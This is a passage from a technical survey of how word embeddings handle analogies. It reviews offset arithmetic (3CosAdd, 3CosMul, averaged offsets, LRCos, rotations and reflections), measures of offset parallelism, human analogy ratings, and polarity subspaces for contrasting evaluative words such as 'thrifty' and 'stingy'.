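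Linzen also reversed the questions. The offset from *debugging* to *debug* is the negative of the offset from *debug* to *debugging*, so reversing both pairs leaves the cosine between their offsets unchanged. If accuracy measured how parallel the offsets were, it should have stayed the same, but it fell by 11 percentage points on average. For the capitals of common countries, accuracy was 90% when the question gave the capital and asked for the country, and 53% when it gave the country and asked for the capital. Across relations, the change in accuracy correlated with the change in the nearest-neighbour baseline (0.72), which suggests that the words near the start word accounted for much of the difference.

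Levy and Goldberg had already run the opposite experiment, the direction-only search that did badly on grammatical questions. Its accuracy on the larger word2vec set was 14.5%, against 62.7% for 3CosAdd. Their error analysis supports the same conclusion. They found that a variant of 3CosAdd that multiplies the similarities gave the right verb in the wrong form more than ten times as often as the wrong verb in the right form. Closeness to the start word is enough to find the verb, but the offset has to supply the form.

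Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, ran 3CosAdd, the nearest-neighbour baseline and the direction-only search on BATS, drawing the possible answers from a dictionary-like database of English. Their results for word2vec make the comparison easy:

| Relation group | 3CosAdd | Nearest to the start word | Offset direction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
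| Inflectional | 77.5% | 39.4% | 35.5% |
| Derivational | 31.9% | 19.6% | 5.4% |
| Encyclopedic | 13.7% | 6.8% | 7.0% |
| Lexicographic | 6.2% | 6.6% | 0.3% |

Using the offset roughly doubles accuracy for inflections and encyclopedic facts. For lexicographic relations, it slightly lowers accuracy. The result is much the same for GloVe (6.0% with the offset, 6.2% without), and OpenAI's embedding model Ada-002 gains very little (9.7% with the offset, 9.0% without).

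Rogers and colleagues grouped the BATS questions by within-pair similarity, the cosine between the start word and its target. With word2vec vectors, 3CosAdd answered 6.3% of questions correctly when this cosine was between 0.4 and 0.5, 27.2% when it was between 0.5 and 0.6, and 78.1% when it was between 0.7 and 0.8. The accuracy of two improved search methods depended on similarity in the same way. Rogers and colleagues see this as a basic limit on the approach, since a word is related to many others and can't be close to all of them at once.

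They also give an example in which closeness can't explain the result, because the start word is always *marry*, the target is always *remarry*, and only the example pair changes. Of the ten pairs they show, *apply* and *reapply* lead to the right answer. *Acquire* and *reacquire* lead to *fiancée*, *tell* and *retell* lead to *betrothed*, and most of the others lead to *marries* or *marrying*. The prefix *re-* has a very regular meaning in English, yet its offset varies enough between verbs to change the answer.

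### Three terms in one score

All of these results have a common explanation in a short piece of algebra from Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*. Write o_a for the offset of the example pair, a\* − a, and o_b for the offset of the pair being tested, b\* − b. 3CosAdd scores the target b\* by its cosine with b + o_a. Leaving out the division by the vectors' lengths, that score is

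(b + o_a) · b\* = b · b\* + o_a · b\*

The target is the start word plus its own offset, so b\* in the last term can be replaced by b + o_b. This gives

score ∝ b · b\* + o_a · o_b + o_a · b

The first term is the within-pair similarity, which would be just as high with an example pair about something else. The second term depends on how parallel the two offsets are, and it is the only one that concerns the relation. The third compares the offset with the start word and is the same for every candidate answer, so it can't affect which one is chosen.

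Fournier and colleagues calculated the average size of each term for the 40 BATS relations, using word2vec vectors trained on Google News. The offset term was positive for every relation but almost always smaller than the within-pair term. A search that adds the two will therefore tend to find words close to b, whether or not they lie in the direction of the offset.

Closeness is still a legitimate clue. Levy and Goldberg, and also Fournier and colleagues, point out that if being a capital is the main difference between *Paris* and *France*, the two words should be alike in most other ways. Liu and colleagues found that local similarity between words was better than the parallelogram at predicting the analogies that both people and language models produced. But the total doesn't reliably measure the second term, because a relation can score high when its pairs are close together and low when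 they are far apart, even if the offsets are equally parallel in both cases.

### How parallel would the offsets have to be?

The algebra also explains why the search so often returns the start word when it is allowed to. Schluter, as well as Rogers and colleagues, gave the simpler explanation that offsets are short. If *banana* and *bananas* have nearly the same vector, the difference between them is close to zero, and adding it to *scream* gives a vector that is still closest to *scream*.

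For most pairs, the offset is about as long as the word vectors themselves, or longer. If the word vectors have length 1, the offset has length √(2 − 2cos), where cos is the similarity between the two words in the pair. At a similarity of 0.5, the offset also has length 1. In Rogers and colleagues' word2vec data, the start word and target have a similarity below 0.5 in just over half of the questions, so the offset between them is longer than the word vectors. Fournier and colleagues also found that offsets are about as long as word vectors. Adding an offset moves the start word a long way, but usually to a place with no words nearby.

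Only the direction matters. With vectors of length 1, the target word b\* ranks above the start word b if (b + o_a) · b\* is greater than (b + o_a) · b.

1. Subtracting the right side from the left gives (b + o_a) · o_b > 0, or o_a · o_b > −b · o_b.
2. Since b · b = 1, the quantity −b · o_b equals 1 − cos(b, b\*). The overlap between the two offsets must therefore exceed the cosine distance between the start word and its target.
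3. The squared length of o_b is 2 − 2cos(b, b\*), so that distance is half of |o_b|².
4. The dot product o_a · o_b equals |o_a| |o_b| cos(o_a, o_b). Dividing both sides by |o_a| |o_b| leaves cos(o_a, o_b) > |o_b| / (2|o_a|).

Fournier and colleagues derive the condition in step 2, and the rest is geometry. If the two pairs have the same within-pair similarity, their offsets have the same length, and the condition becomes

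cos(o_a, o_b) > 0.5

The within-pair similarity cancels out. Moving the words of each pair closer together would make the target easier to reach, but it would shorten the offset by the same amount, so the start word would keep its advantage.

Suppose the within-pair similarity is 0.5 for both pairs, the offsets have a cosine of 0.2 with each other, and o_a is at right angles to the start word. Then b + o_a has a cosine of 0.71 with the start word and 0.49 with the target. The target's similarity may well be higher than that of any other remaining word in the vocabulary, so 3CosAdd gets the question right once the start word is excluded.

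For the Google News vectors, the mean cosine between offsets within a relation was 0.295 for inflectional relations, 0.156 for derivational ones, 0.198 for encyclopedic ones and 0.031 for lexicographic ones. These averages are all well below the threshold of 0.5, though some individual questions pass it. The vectors aren't exactly of length 1, but Fournier and colleagues found that the difference was too small to matter much. A typical offset is therefore far from parallel enough to get from the start word to the target without the exclusion rule.

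### Parallel offsets from the wrong pairs

Offsets that fall short of 0.5 fail the test, but they may still contain some regularity. Two random vectors in 300 dimensions are usually almost at right angles, so a mean cosine of 0.2 between offsets needs some explanation. It might reflect a consistent relation between the words, or something less interesting.

Schluter describes the less interesting possibility, that the embedding only groups words with similar contexts. *Frenchman*, *Spaniard* and *Dane* end up in one region, and *French*, *Spanish* and *Danish* in another. This grouping doesn't require the offset from *Danish* to *Dane* to match the offset from *French* to *Frenchman*. Swapping the vectors of *Frenchman* and *Spaniard* would ruin the analogies without changing the average similarity within the group.

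Schluter adds that the familiar diagrams of word pairs joined by parallel lines are not conclusive evidence. They are made with principal component analysis, which reduces the space to the two directions in which the chosen words vary most. If the words form two clusters, the diagram will usually show one on each side, and the lines between them will look roughly parallel.

The hand-built space for praise and blame has the same problem. Its coordinates were firmness, thrift and evaluation, and the correctly matched offsets, *firm* to *pig-headed* and *thrifty* to *stingy*, were both (0, 0, −2), with a cosine of 1. Now match the words wrongly:

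- *firm* to *stingy* is (0, 1, −1) − (1, 0, 1) = (−1, 1, −2)
- *thrifty* to *pig-headed* is (1, 0, −1) − (0, 1, 1) = (1, −1, −2)

The dot product of these offsets is −1 − 1 + 4 = 2, and each has length √6, so their cosine is 2/6, or 1/3. They are partly parallel because both go from a word of praise to a word of blame, though neither keeps the description the same. A cosine of 1/3 is higher than the average for correctly matched pairs in any of the four BATS groups.

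In a worse constructed case, each of the four words has its own descriptive coordinate, so *firm* and *pig-headed* no longer share firmness, while the evaluation coordinate is unchanged. The offsets then have a cosine of 2/3 whether the words are matched correctly or wrongly. That is above the 0.5 threshold, but the offsets contain no information about which word of blame belongs with which word of praise. Adding *pig-headed* minus *firm* to *thrifty* would give a vector exactly as close to *stingy* as to any other word of blame built in the same way, except *pig-headed* itself.

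Fournier and colleagues therefore use two measures. *Offset concentration* is the mean cosine between all the offsets of a relation. It would be 1 for the correct pairs in the original hand-built space and 1/3 for the wrong ones. *Pairing consistency* measures whether the correct pairs are more parallel than wrong pairs made from the same words. To calculate it, they keep the start words of a relation in place, shuffle the target words, and compare the cosines between the true offsets with those between the shuffled ones. They average the results over 50 shuffles.

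The comparison uses the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a cosine drawn at random from the true offsets is higher than one drawn at random from the shuffled offsets, counting ties as half. A score of 1 means the true offsets are always more parallel, and 0.5 means the pairing makes no difference. The original hand-built space would score 1, and the version with separate descriptions would score 0.5.

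These are the results for the Google News vectors, along with the accuracy of 3CosAdd:

| Relation group | Concentration, correct pairs | Concentration, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency | Accuracy, inputs excluded | Accuracy, inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 | 68.6% | 9.9% |
| Derivational | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 | 15.8% | 0.5% |
| Encyclopedic | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 | 19.8% | 20.3% |
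| Lexicographic | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 | 6.3% | 0.6% |

Encyclopedic relations have the second-highest concentration, but most of it remains after the shuffling. The offset from *France* to *Beijing* is nearly as parallel to the others as the offset from *France* to *Paris*. This suggests that 3CosAdd answers questions about capitals by using the offset to move from the region of countries towards the region of capitals, then choosing *Paris* because it is close to *France*. This works for finding the right word, but it doesn't require a constant offset from each country to its own capital.

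The encyclopedic group is also the only one in which allowing the input words doesn't reduce accuracy. This is probably because relations such as the colours of things and the languages of countries have repeated answers, as with *snow* and *sugar*, and the exclusion rule forbids some of them.

Fournier and colleagues then paired words from different relations, such as singular nouns with past-tense verbs. These artificial relations all had a pairing consistency of about 0.5, as expected, but many had a higher concentration than the real ones. Pairs that combined start words from the lexicographic group with target words from another group had a mean cosine of 0.134, more than four times the 0.031 for the genuine pairs. Some concentration remained when either the start words or the target words were chosen at random, and it disappeared only when both were.

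A third measure makes offsets look more regular than either of these. It takes the average direction of all the offsets in a relation and calculates how similar each offset is to that average. The difficulty is that every offset is part of the average it is compared with. Fournier and colleagues show that, for N pairs, the mean similarity is

√(1/N + (N − 1)/N × concentration)

With 50 pairs and no concentration, the offsets would have a mean cosine of 0.14 with their own average. The lexicographic relations, with a concentration of 0.031, would reach about 0.22. With only four pairs, unrelated offsets would reach 0.5, so a direction built from a few word pairs can easily seem to fit all of them.

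### Some of the regularities are real

Fournier and colleagues think researchers should stop using the standard analogy test, because the closeness of the word vectors masks the similarity between offsets, and because parallel offsets wouldn't prove that the vectors encode a relation. But they also conclude that word embeddings do encode linguistic regularities. Earlier critics had often treated the failure of the test as a failure of the vectors.

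The evidence for the second half is strongest for grammatical relations. For inflectional relations, correctly matched offsets are more parallel than shuffled ones about 85% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with Schluter's view that analogies, as the test defines them, arise more or less by chance. The training objective doesn't explicitly reward the right pairing, but patterns in the text can produce it. A plural noun differs from its singular in much the same contexts whatever the noun refers to, as the account based on shared attributes would predict. The results for semantic relations are much weaker, and in their later paper Fournier and Dunbar say that embeddings "(weakly)" encode regularities as directions.

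The choice of measure also changes which embeddings look good. Fournier and colleagues tested six, including word2vec and Numberbatch, which combines text with a hand-assembled database of general knowledge. Numberbatch had the highest pairing consistency in all four groups, reaching 0.924 for inflections, but on the standard analogy test it answered only 36.0% of the inflectional questions correctly, compared with 68.6% for word2vec.

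Pairing consistency measures how often true offsets are more parallel than shuffled ones, but not by how much, so a high score doesn't guarantee that adding an offset will give a useful result. Numberbatch's inflectional offsets have a mean cosine of 0.357, which is still below the threshold for beating the start word. The score is best understood as evidence that the vectors encode a relation to some degree.

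### Why synonyms and antonyms matter most here

The lexicographic group is the part of BATS most relevant to words of praise and blame, because it includes synonyms and antonyms. *Firm* and *pig-headed* are close to synonyms in what they describe and close to antonyms in what they imply about the person. The group's synonyms are either exact, such as *sofa* and *couch*, or different in intensity, such as *cry* and *scream*. Its antonyms are either gradable, such as *clean* and *dirty*, or binary, such as *up* and *down*. *Good* and *bad*, the obvious choice for an evaluative axis, are gradable antonyms.

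Offsets also do worst on lexicographic relations. Word2vec's pairing consistency of 0.539 means that the true offsets beat the shuffled ones about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. None of the six embeddings scored above 0.552. With the input words allowed as answers, 3CosAdd correctly answered about six questions in a thousand. *On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests* (2022) later found that the example pair reduced the information in the predictions for these relations, even though the offsets were slightly more parallel than chance.

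The average hides some variation. Gladkova and colleagues reported accuracy for each relation separately, using vectors made by compressing a table of word counts. With the best window size for each relation, accuracy was 33% for binary antonyms, 19% for gradable antonyms, 19% for exact synonyms and 13% for synonyms of different intensity, the relation most like the step from *firm* to *obstinate* to *pig-headed*. The input words were excluded as possible answers, so the closeness of antonyms' vectors may account for much of the success with antonyms.

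Still, the lexicographic results do not directly measure evaluative offsets. Synonymy is symmetric, so the offset between *sofa* and *couch* could point either way. Antonyms do have opposite ends, but *up* and *down* differ in height while *clean* and *dirty* differ in cleanliness, and there is no obvious reason why those differences should be parallel. The group also contains parts of things and members of categories. If every pair in a list ran from praise to blame, the pairs would share an attribute that these lists lack, and their offsets could be more consistent.

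Such a list would need more lenient scoring. *Stingy*, *miserly* and *tight-fisted* are all acceptable critical words for a *thrifty* person, but a test with one right answer would reject two of them. Newman-Griffis, Lai and Fosler-Lussier (2017), in *Insights into Analogy Completion from the Biomedical Domain*, argue that the standard method rests on assumptions about analogies that often fail outside the usual test sets. BATS accepts several answers to some questions, although Rogers and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every acceptable answer.

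Questions about good and bad have a further difficulty that questions about grammar don't. The nearest neighbour of a singular noun is often its plural, so closeness helps the program even when the offset is poor. The nearest neighbour of *thrifty* is more likely to be *frugal*, which is another compliment. If so, closeness will pull the search towards words that keep both the description and the approval, and the offset alone must overcome that pull.

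## Can more word pairs or a different operation do better than one offset?

An embedding can contain information about a relation and still score low with 3CosAdd. The search may weigh the similarities badly, the example pair may be poor, or addition may be the wrong operation. Researchers have tried to fix each of these problems.

### Multiplying the similarities

In the question about London, England and Baghdad, 3CosAdd chose *Mosul* over *Iraq* because one large similarity can decide a sum. Levy and Goldberg proposed multiplying the similarities instead, a method they called 3CosMul:

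return the word x, other than a, a\* and b, that maximises cos(x, b) × cos(x, a\*) / (cos(x, a) + ε)

The ε is 0.001 and prevents division by zero. In a product, ratios matter instead of differences. *Iraq* is 18% more similar to *England* than *Mosul* is and 16% less similar to *Baghdad*, so these two effects nearly cancel. *Iraq* scores higher, 0.736 to 0.691, because it is less similar to *London* than *Mosul* is.

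Cosines can be negative, which would make the product meaningless, so for embeddings Levy and Goldberg first converted each cosine to (cos + 1)/2. The scores for *Iraq* and *Mosul* above use the unconverted cosines. With the conversion, *Mosul* again scores higher, 0.87 to 0.83, because the similarities to *England*, 0.153 and 0.130, become 0.577 and 0.565, which differ by only 2%.

Vectors of positive PMI values, with one entry for each context and no training, have no negative cosines and don't need the conversion. They also gained far more from 3CosMul:

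| Vectors | Question set | 3CosAdd | 3CosMul |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | Grammatical (2013) | 54.0% | 59.1% |
| word2vec | word2vec set | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| PMI values | Grammatical (2013) | 29.0% | 56.8% |
| PMI values | word2vec set | 45.1% | 68.2% |

The conversion may explain part of that difference. Levy and Goldberg's explanation is that aspects of a word's meaning differ more in scale in the PMI vectors, so one aspect can more easily dominate a sum. The untrained vectors still ended up about as accurate as word2vec, which supports the theory that the regularities are already in the word counts.

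3CosMul still makes some crude mistakes. With word2vec vectors, it wrongly returned *Fresno* for 82 questions about cities and states, and 39% of its errors were wrong answers that it returned at least ten times for the same relation. It is also only a search rule and produces no vector for the relation, so it can't be used to place words on a scale or move a representation.

### Averaging the offsets

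*Queen* is also the name of a band, so the offset from *king* to *queen* includes something about music. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, reduced the influence of such quirks by averaging over many pairs. Their method, 3CosAvg, returns the word nearest to b + d, where d is the average offset of n example pairs:

d = (1/n) × [(a₁\* − a₁) + (a₂\* − a₂) + ... + (aₙ\* − aₙ)]

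Suppose each offset is the sum of a step that all the pairs share and a quirk specific to that pair. Averaging n offsets keeps the shared step at full length. If the quirks point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, leaving a remainder about 1/√n as long as a single quirk, or a seventh as long with 50 pairs. But averaging can't remove an unwanted difference that all the pairs have in common. If every word of blame in a list is more colloquial than the word of praise it's paired with, the average offset will include that difference in informality no matter how long the list is.

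The formula can also be rearranged:

d = (mean of the target words) − (mean of the start words)

The average offset d is the mean of the target vectors minus the mean of the start vectors, so it would stay the same if the pairs were shuffled to match *France* with *Beijing* and *China* with *Paris*. It therefore contains no information about which target belongs to which start word. 3CosAvg can return *Paris* for *France*, rather than another capital, only because of where the vector for *France* lies. Pairing consistency depends on the individual offsets, so one has to measure it before averaging.

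Averaging offsets can also make a weak direction look strong. Fournier and colleagues showed that 50 unrelated offsets have a mean cosine of about 0.14 with their own average, because that average includes them.

Testing the average on pairs that were not used to compute it avoids this problem, because unrelated offsets would then score about zero. The offsets for the lexicographic relations in BATS have a mean cosine of 0.031 with each other. If they are all equally long, an offset should have a cosine of about 0.22 with an average that includes it and about 0.14 with one that doesn't. So the offsets share some direction, but over a third of its apparent strength comes from including the tested pair in the average. For each BATS relation, Drozd and colleagues computed the average from 48 pairs and tested it on the other two. With word2vec vectors, accuracy rose for all four groups of relations,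 though only from 9.1% to 9.6% for lexicographic relations.

Averaging looks much worse when the search can return the start word. Ishibashi, Sudoh and colleagues (2020) allowed this in *Reflection-based Word Attribute Transfer*, when they changed male words into female ones and the reverse. With word2vec vectors, the single offset that had done best on a separate set of pairs was right 62.5% of the time, and the average offset only 12.5%. For capitals and countries, the figures were 64% and 36%. The male–female test had only 12 word pairs, but the result is what we would expect from the algebra. The target beats the start word only if the added vector has a large enough dot product with the offset from the start word to the target. Averaging improves the added vector's direction but shortens it, and the resulting dot product is the mean of those for the single offsets, so a well-chosen single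 offset can do better.

### Finding the right class of word

If an average offset mainly moves the search towards the right class of words, a program might do better to identify that class directly. This is the idea behind LRCos, which Drozd and colleagues proposed in the same paper. For the analogy between Japan and Tokyo, the question becomes "which word belongs to the same class as *Tokyo* and is closest to *France*?" The score of a candidate x is

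P(x belongs to the target class) × cos(x, b)

The probability comes from logistic regression, a standard classifier that learns a weight for each entry of the vector. Its positive examples are the known target words, such as *Tokyo* and *Beijing*. Its negative examples are the start words, such as *Japan* and *China*, plus some random words. These are the results on BATS with word2vec vectors:

| Relation group | 3CosAdd | 3CosAvg | LRCos |
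|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | 61.0% | 69.8% | 87.2% |
| Derivational | 11.2% | 15.2% | 45.6% |
| Encyclopedic | 26.5% | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Lexicographic | 9.1% | 9.6% | 15.4% |

With GloVe vectors, 3CosAvg beat LRCos on encyclopedic relations, by 44.8% to 40.6%. But LRCos's jump in accuracy on derivational relations shows that the vectors contained much information that 3CosAdd didn't recover. The jump doesn't show that the relation is a constant offset, because LRCos never subtracts one word of a pair from the other. Drozd and colleagues also tried to train a classifier on the offsets themselves, but this didn't work.

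They suggest that lexicographic relations gain less because their target words often don't form a class. The targets in the synonym list include nouns, verbs and adjectives whose only common feature is that each has a synonym. Words of blame might be easier because they all express disapproval, although the classifier would have to learn that and not some other feature of the examples.

The remaining errors are often partly right. Given *ask* and *asks*, LRCos turned *happen* into *realizes*, which has the right ending but is the wrong verb. A wrong answer can also score only slightly higher than the right one. For the actor Johnny Depp's occupation, *screenwriter* scored 0.36 and *actor* 0.35. More examples might not help much. In a separate test on Russian noun endings, with up to a thousand pairs available, the accuracy of both LRCos and 3CosAvg levelled off at about 50 pairs on average.

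Completing an analogy is also easier than judging whether two given words have a particular relation. Bouraoui, Jameel and Schockaert (2018), in *Relation Induction in Word Embeddings Revisited*, computed the average offset from capitals to their countries, added it to the first word of a pair, and took the cosine with the second word. The cosine was 0.73 for *Madrid* and *Spain*, but 0.84 for *horse* and *horses* and 0.79 for *boy* and *girl*. Even *Spain* and *Madrid*, in the wrong order, scored 0.68. The cause is again within-pair similarity, because two words that start close together usually stay close after one of them moves.

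Bouraoui and colleagues then tested the method on all of BATS, with about five incorrect pairs for every correct one. With the Google News vectors, a mean of 38% of the pairs accepted by the average offset were correct, compared with 49% for LRCos. A high cosine with b + d is therefore poor evidence that a relation holds.

### Rotations, linear maps and mirrors

All of these methods except LRCos and 3CosMul assume that a relation adds the same vector to every word. This can fail, as it does on the circle of months, where "one month later" is a 30-degree rotation and so gives each month a different offset.

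Ethayarajh (2019), in *Rotate King to get Queen*, compared three kinds of operation:

- A *translation* adds a vector: x becomes x + d.
- An *orthogonal map* multiplies by a matrix R that preserves all lengths and angles: x becomes Rx. Rotations and reflections are of this kind.
- A *linear map* multiplies by any matrix A, so it can also stretch and squash the space: x becomes Ax.

Orthogonal and linear maps are harder to fit than a translation because they have many more values to estimate. In 300 dimensions, a translation has 300 free numbers, an orthogonal map has 44,850 and a linear map has 90,000. Fifty word pairs provide only 15,000 numbers to fit them to. Infinitely many linear maps would send all 50 start words exactly to their targets, and most would be useless for a new word.

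Ethayarajh avoided this by not fitting the matrices to the word pairs. The procedure was to compute the average offset d, add it to 2000 random words, and find the matrices that came closest to reproducing the result. These are some of the accuracies on the word2vec question set, with GloVe vectors:

| Relation | Translation | Orthogonal map | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 14 | 78.2% | 76.1% | 79.8% |
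| Opposites | 51.7% | 62.1% | 58.6% |
| Currencies | 26.7% | 30.0% | 46.7% |
| Cities and states | 92.6% | 52.9% | 89.7% |

The result for opposites is only weakly encouraging for good and bad, because it amounts to about three more word pairs, and the pairs in that category are mostly words like *aware* and *unaware*, which differ by a prefix. The average offset also came from the test pairs themselves, so all the accuracies are probably too high. Because Ethayarajh fitted the matrices to imitate a translation, their similar accuracy mainly shows that a matrix can do so, not that any relation really is a rotation. Ethayarajh concludes only that a system that uses word vectors could represent relations with simple matrices, so poor performance at vector arithmetic needn't mean that an embedding is bad.

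Bouraoui and colleagues fit linear maps to real word pairs. To make this possible, they first compressed the start words' vectors to about half as many dimensions as there were pairs. They argue that a linear map suits more relations than a translation does, including the part-whole relation, but needs more examples to estimate reliably.

Ishibashi and colleagues chose a more restricted operation, reflection in a mirror. Adding an offset requires knowing which way to go: the man-to-woman offset is right for *king*, but for *queen* one has to subtract it, and for *person* one should do neither. A reflection handles all three cases with one formula:

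Ref(v) = v − 2 × [(v − c) · a / (a · a)] × a

Here c is a point on the mirror and a is the direction perpendicular to it. The formula moves a word to the same distance on the other side, so reflecting it twice brings it back, and a word on the mirror stays where it is. This would be ideal for switching between good and bad, because *thrifty* and *stingy* would swap places and a neutral word like *carburettor* would stay the same.

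But one mirror for all antonyms got none of them right, with either word2vec or GloVe. When a neural network trained on 1354 antonym pairs chose a separate mirror for each word, accuracy on new pairs rose to 28.8% with word2vec and 33.5% with GloVe. This version also left unchanged all 1000 sampled words that had no antonym in the data. An ordinary neural network with no mirror scored slightly higher on the antonyms, but it changed about 98% of the words it should have left alone.

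Using a different mirror for every word gives up the idea that the relation has a single direction. The score of zero for a single mirror isn't surprising, since the difference between *up* and *down* is not the same as the difference between *clean* and *dirty*. Pairs that all match a word of praise with a word of blame might share a mirror, but Ishibashi and colleagues didn't test such a list.

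### Do good analogies form parallelograms?

Better methods for finding the fourth corner of a parallelogram are only useful if good analogies form parallelograms. When Peterson and colleagues had people complete analogies, similarity to the third word alone predicted their answers slightly better than the parallelogram rule did. With GloVe vectors, similarity ranked 57% of the human answers on which the two rules differed higher than the parallelogram rule did.

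People may choose similar words because they are in a hurry, so Peterson and colleagues also had people rate how similar the relations in two word pairs were, on a scale from 1 to 7. The cosine between the offsets predicted these ratings best for relations such as that between *farmer* and *tractor*. It failed completely for similar words, such as *car* and *auto*, and for contrasting ones, such as *old* and *young*. This suggests that offsets may also handle evaluative shifts poorly, since these combine similar descriptions with contrasting judgments.

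Two further experiments found problems that no embedding could fix if each word pair has one fixed offset. The cosine between two offsets is the same whichever comes first, but people's ratings sometimes depend on the order. When *angry* and *smile* came before *exhausted* and *run*, the average rating was 4.76, presumably because angry people don't want to smile and exhausted people don't want to run. In the opposite order it was 2.36, perhaps because running makes people exhausted but smiling doesn't make them angry. Order made a statistically significant difference in 75 of 500 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 25.

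Distances must also obey the triangle inequality, so if A is near B and B is near C, A can't be very far from C. But *nurse* and *patient* make a good analogy with *mother* and *baby*, and *mother* and *baby* make a good one with *frog* and *tadpole*, while *nurse* and *patient* make a poor one with *frog* and *tadpole*. Ratings clearly violated the inequality in 9 of 12 such sets. Peterson and colleagues had designed the sets to produce violations, so the count doesn't measure how common violations are. Still, the ratings show that two words can be related in more than one way, and that people pick a different relation depending on which pair they compare them with. Vectors that change with context might be able to capture this.

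Liu and colleagues found support for the parallelogram when they compared people with six language models. They had 390 people rate 4,048 completed analogies. When the models' answers to a problem fitted the parallelogram better than the human answers did, they also tended to get higher ratings (a standardised coefficient of 0.205). Answers closer to the third word got slightly lower ratings, if anything (−0.097).

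Plain similarity still covered more of people's answers. The 0.1% of the 2.2-million-word vocabulary most similar to the third word included 84% of the human answers, compared with 78% for the parallelogram. The models' advantage also came mostly from avoiding bad answers. When only the most common answers to each problem were compared, no model did significantly better than people. But even among these answers, those that fit the parallelogram better tended to get higher ratings.

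Liu and colleagues found little evidence that the models produce good analogies because their own internal vectors form parallelograms. They tested this in the four models whose internals they could access. Parallelogram fit in GloVe predicted people's ratings with a coefficient of 0.193, compared with only 0.033 to 0.094 for fit in the models' internal vectors for single words. Fit in vectors computed with the whole analogy as context was an even weaker predictor. A parallelogram in GloVe can therefore be a sign of a good analogy even if neither people nor models used one to produce it.

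Liu and colleagues also tried to make the parallelograms more accurate. They trained an adapter, a single transformation applied to every GloVe vector, on 123,454 analogies built from 4,422 word pairs. The parallelogram's top-ranked answer then matched a human answer 9.8% of the time, up from 4.8%, and the human answer was in the top ten 29.9% of the time, up from 22.4%. The correlation between parallelogram fit and people's ratings of the analogies rose from 0.16 to 0.24, which still accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the ratings.

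The training data contained none of the word pairs from the test, but it covered the same kinds of relation because both drew on the same 1991 classification. The adapter may have learned to straighten only those relations. If so, it would do little for relations it had never seen.

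## Can vector arithmetic turn a word of praise into a word of blame?

*Thrifty* and *stingy* fit into many of the same sentences. A person can be too thrifty, or too stingy, to turn on the heating. Embeddings therefore tend to put such pairs close together, along with plain opposites such as *good* and *bad*. Rothe and Schütze made the most direct attempt to separate such words in *Word Embedding Calculus in Meaningful Ultradense Subspaces* (2016). They argue that the vectors of opposites should be inverses of each other in some respect, not near neighbours.

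Two word vectors can be close and still encode a difference in judgment. If both have length 1 and their cosine is 0.8, the offset between them has length 0.63, which is large enough to include such a difference. The difficulty is finding the part of the offset that encodes the judgment.

### Why "opposite" has no offset

Suppose adding some vector d turns a word into its opposite, so that *good* + d = *bad*. *Good* is also the opposite of *bad*, so *bad* + d = *good*. Combining the two equations gives *good* + 2d = *good*, so d would have to be zero, and *good* and *bad* would have to be the same point.

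In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested parallelograms inside Llama-2-7b, a language model from Meta. They expected little success with opposites because *possible* minus *impossible* would have to equal *impossible* minus *possible*.

The argument applies to the relation in general, but not to every list of pairs. If the word with the negative prefix always comes second, as in *aware* and *unaware*, the offsets can share a direction. But if the order within each pair were random, the offsets would average out to about zero, however sharp the contrasts were.

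An offset can also represent a shift from favourable to unfavourable, because the shift has a direction. If d leads from *thrifty* to *stingy*, then −d leads back, and the two need not be equal. But someone has to know whether each word is favourable or unfavourable before applying the offset. With word2vec vectors, the accuracy of the gender offset that Ishibashi and colleagues chose fell from 62.5% to 25% when the program added it to every word, male or female. It also changed 28% of a sample of words that have no gender, although with GloVe vectors it changed fewer than 1%. A praise-to-blame offset would likewise risk changing neutral words such as *carburettor*, and it would push *stingy*, which is already an insult, further in the unfavourable direction.

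### One dimension for polarity

Rothe and Schütze avoid that problem by changing a single coordinate of the word's own vector, which they call *polarity* and which runs from negative to positive. Ordinary embeddings have no such coordinate, so Rothe and Schütze create one with the DENSIFIER method, which Rothe, Ebert and Schütze (2016) introduced in *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation*.

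DENSIFIER starts from sentiment lexicons, which are lists of words labelled positive or negative. It then looks for an orthogonal matrix Q and multiplies each word's vector e by it to get a new vector u = Qe. Training adjusts Q in two ways:

- It pushes words with different labels apart along the polarity coordinate, such as *war* and *peace*.
- It pulls words with the same label together along that coordinate, such as *like* and *peace*.

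Each adjustment leaves Q slightly non-orthogonal, so the program replaces it with the nearest orthogonal matrix before continuing. The final Q only rotates or reflects the space, so it neither adds nor removes information. A word's polarity is the dot product of its original vector with a fixed unit vector a.

A little algebra shows how this direction is related to an ordinary offset. Suppose that every positive word already scores above every negative one. The total distance between positive and negative words along a is then

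(number of pairs) × a · (mean of the positive words − mean of the negative words)

This is largest when a points from the negative mean to the positive mean. Pushing positive and negative words apart would therefore produce much the same direction as an average offset. Pulling positive words together tilts it away from directions in which they differ a lot from each other.

Like an average offset, the axis doesn't encode which words belong together. Training would treat *war* and *broccoli* the same way as the opposites *war* and *peace* if *broccoli* had a positive label. The method therefore needs few labels, and Rothe and colleagues found that about 300 labelled words were enough. But any information that links *thrifty* to *stingy* in particular has to come from the other coordinates.

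Rothe and Schütze also gave concreteness, frequency and part of speech their own coordinates. Everything else, including the informality that separates *clunker* from *automobile*, goes into an unlabelled remainder. They assume that the labelled properties don't correlate, and warn that this may not hold for sentiment and the rest of a word's meaning. If the negative words in the lexicons are more often slang than the positive ones, the polarity axis will partly capture slang, even though it is at right angles to all the other coordinates.

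### Antonyms, neutral words and spectra

Write u_p for the vector that keeps a word's polarity coordinate and sets all the others to zero. Rothe and Schütze define three operations with it:

- antonym = the word nearest to u − 2u_p
- neutral version = the word nearest to u − u_p
- polarity spectrum = the words nearest to u + x u_p, as x takes every value

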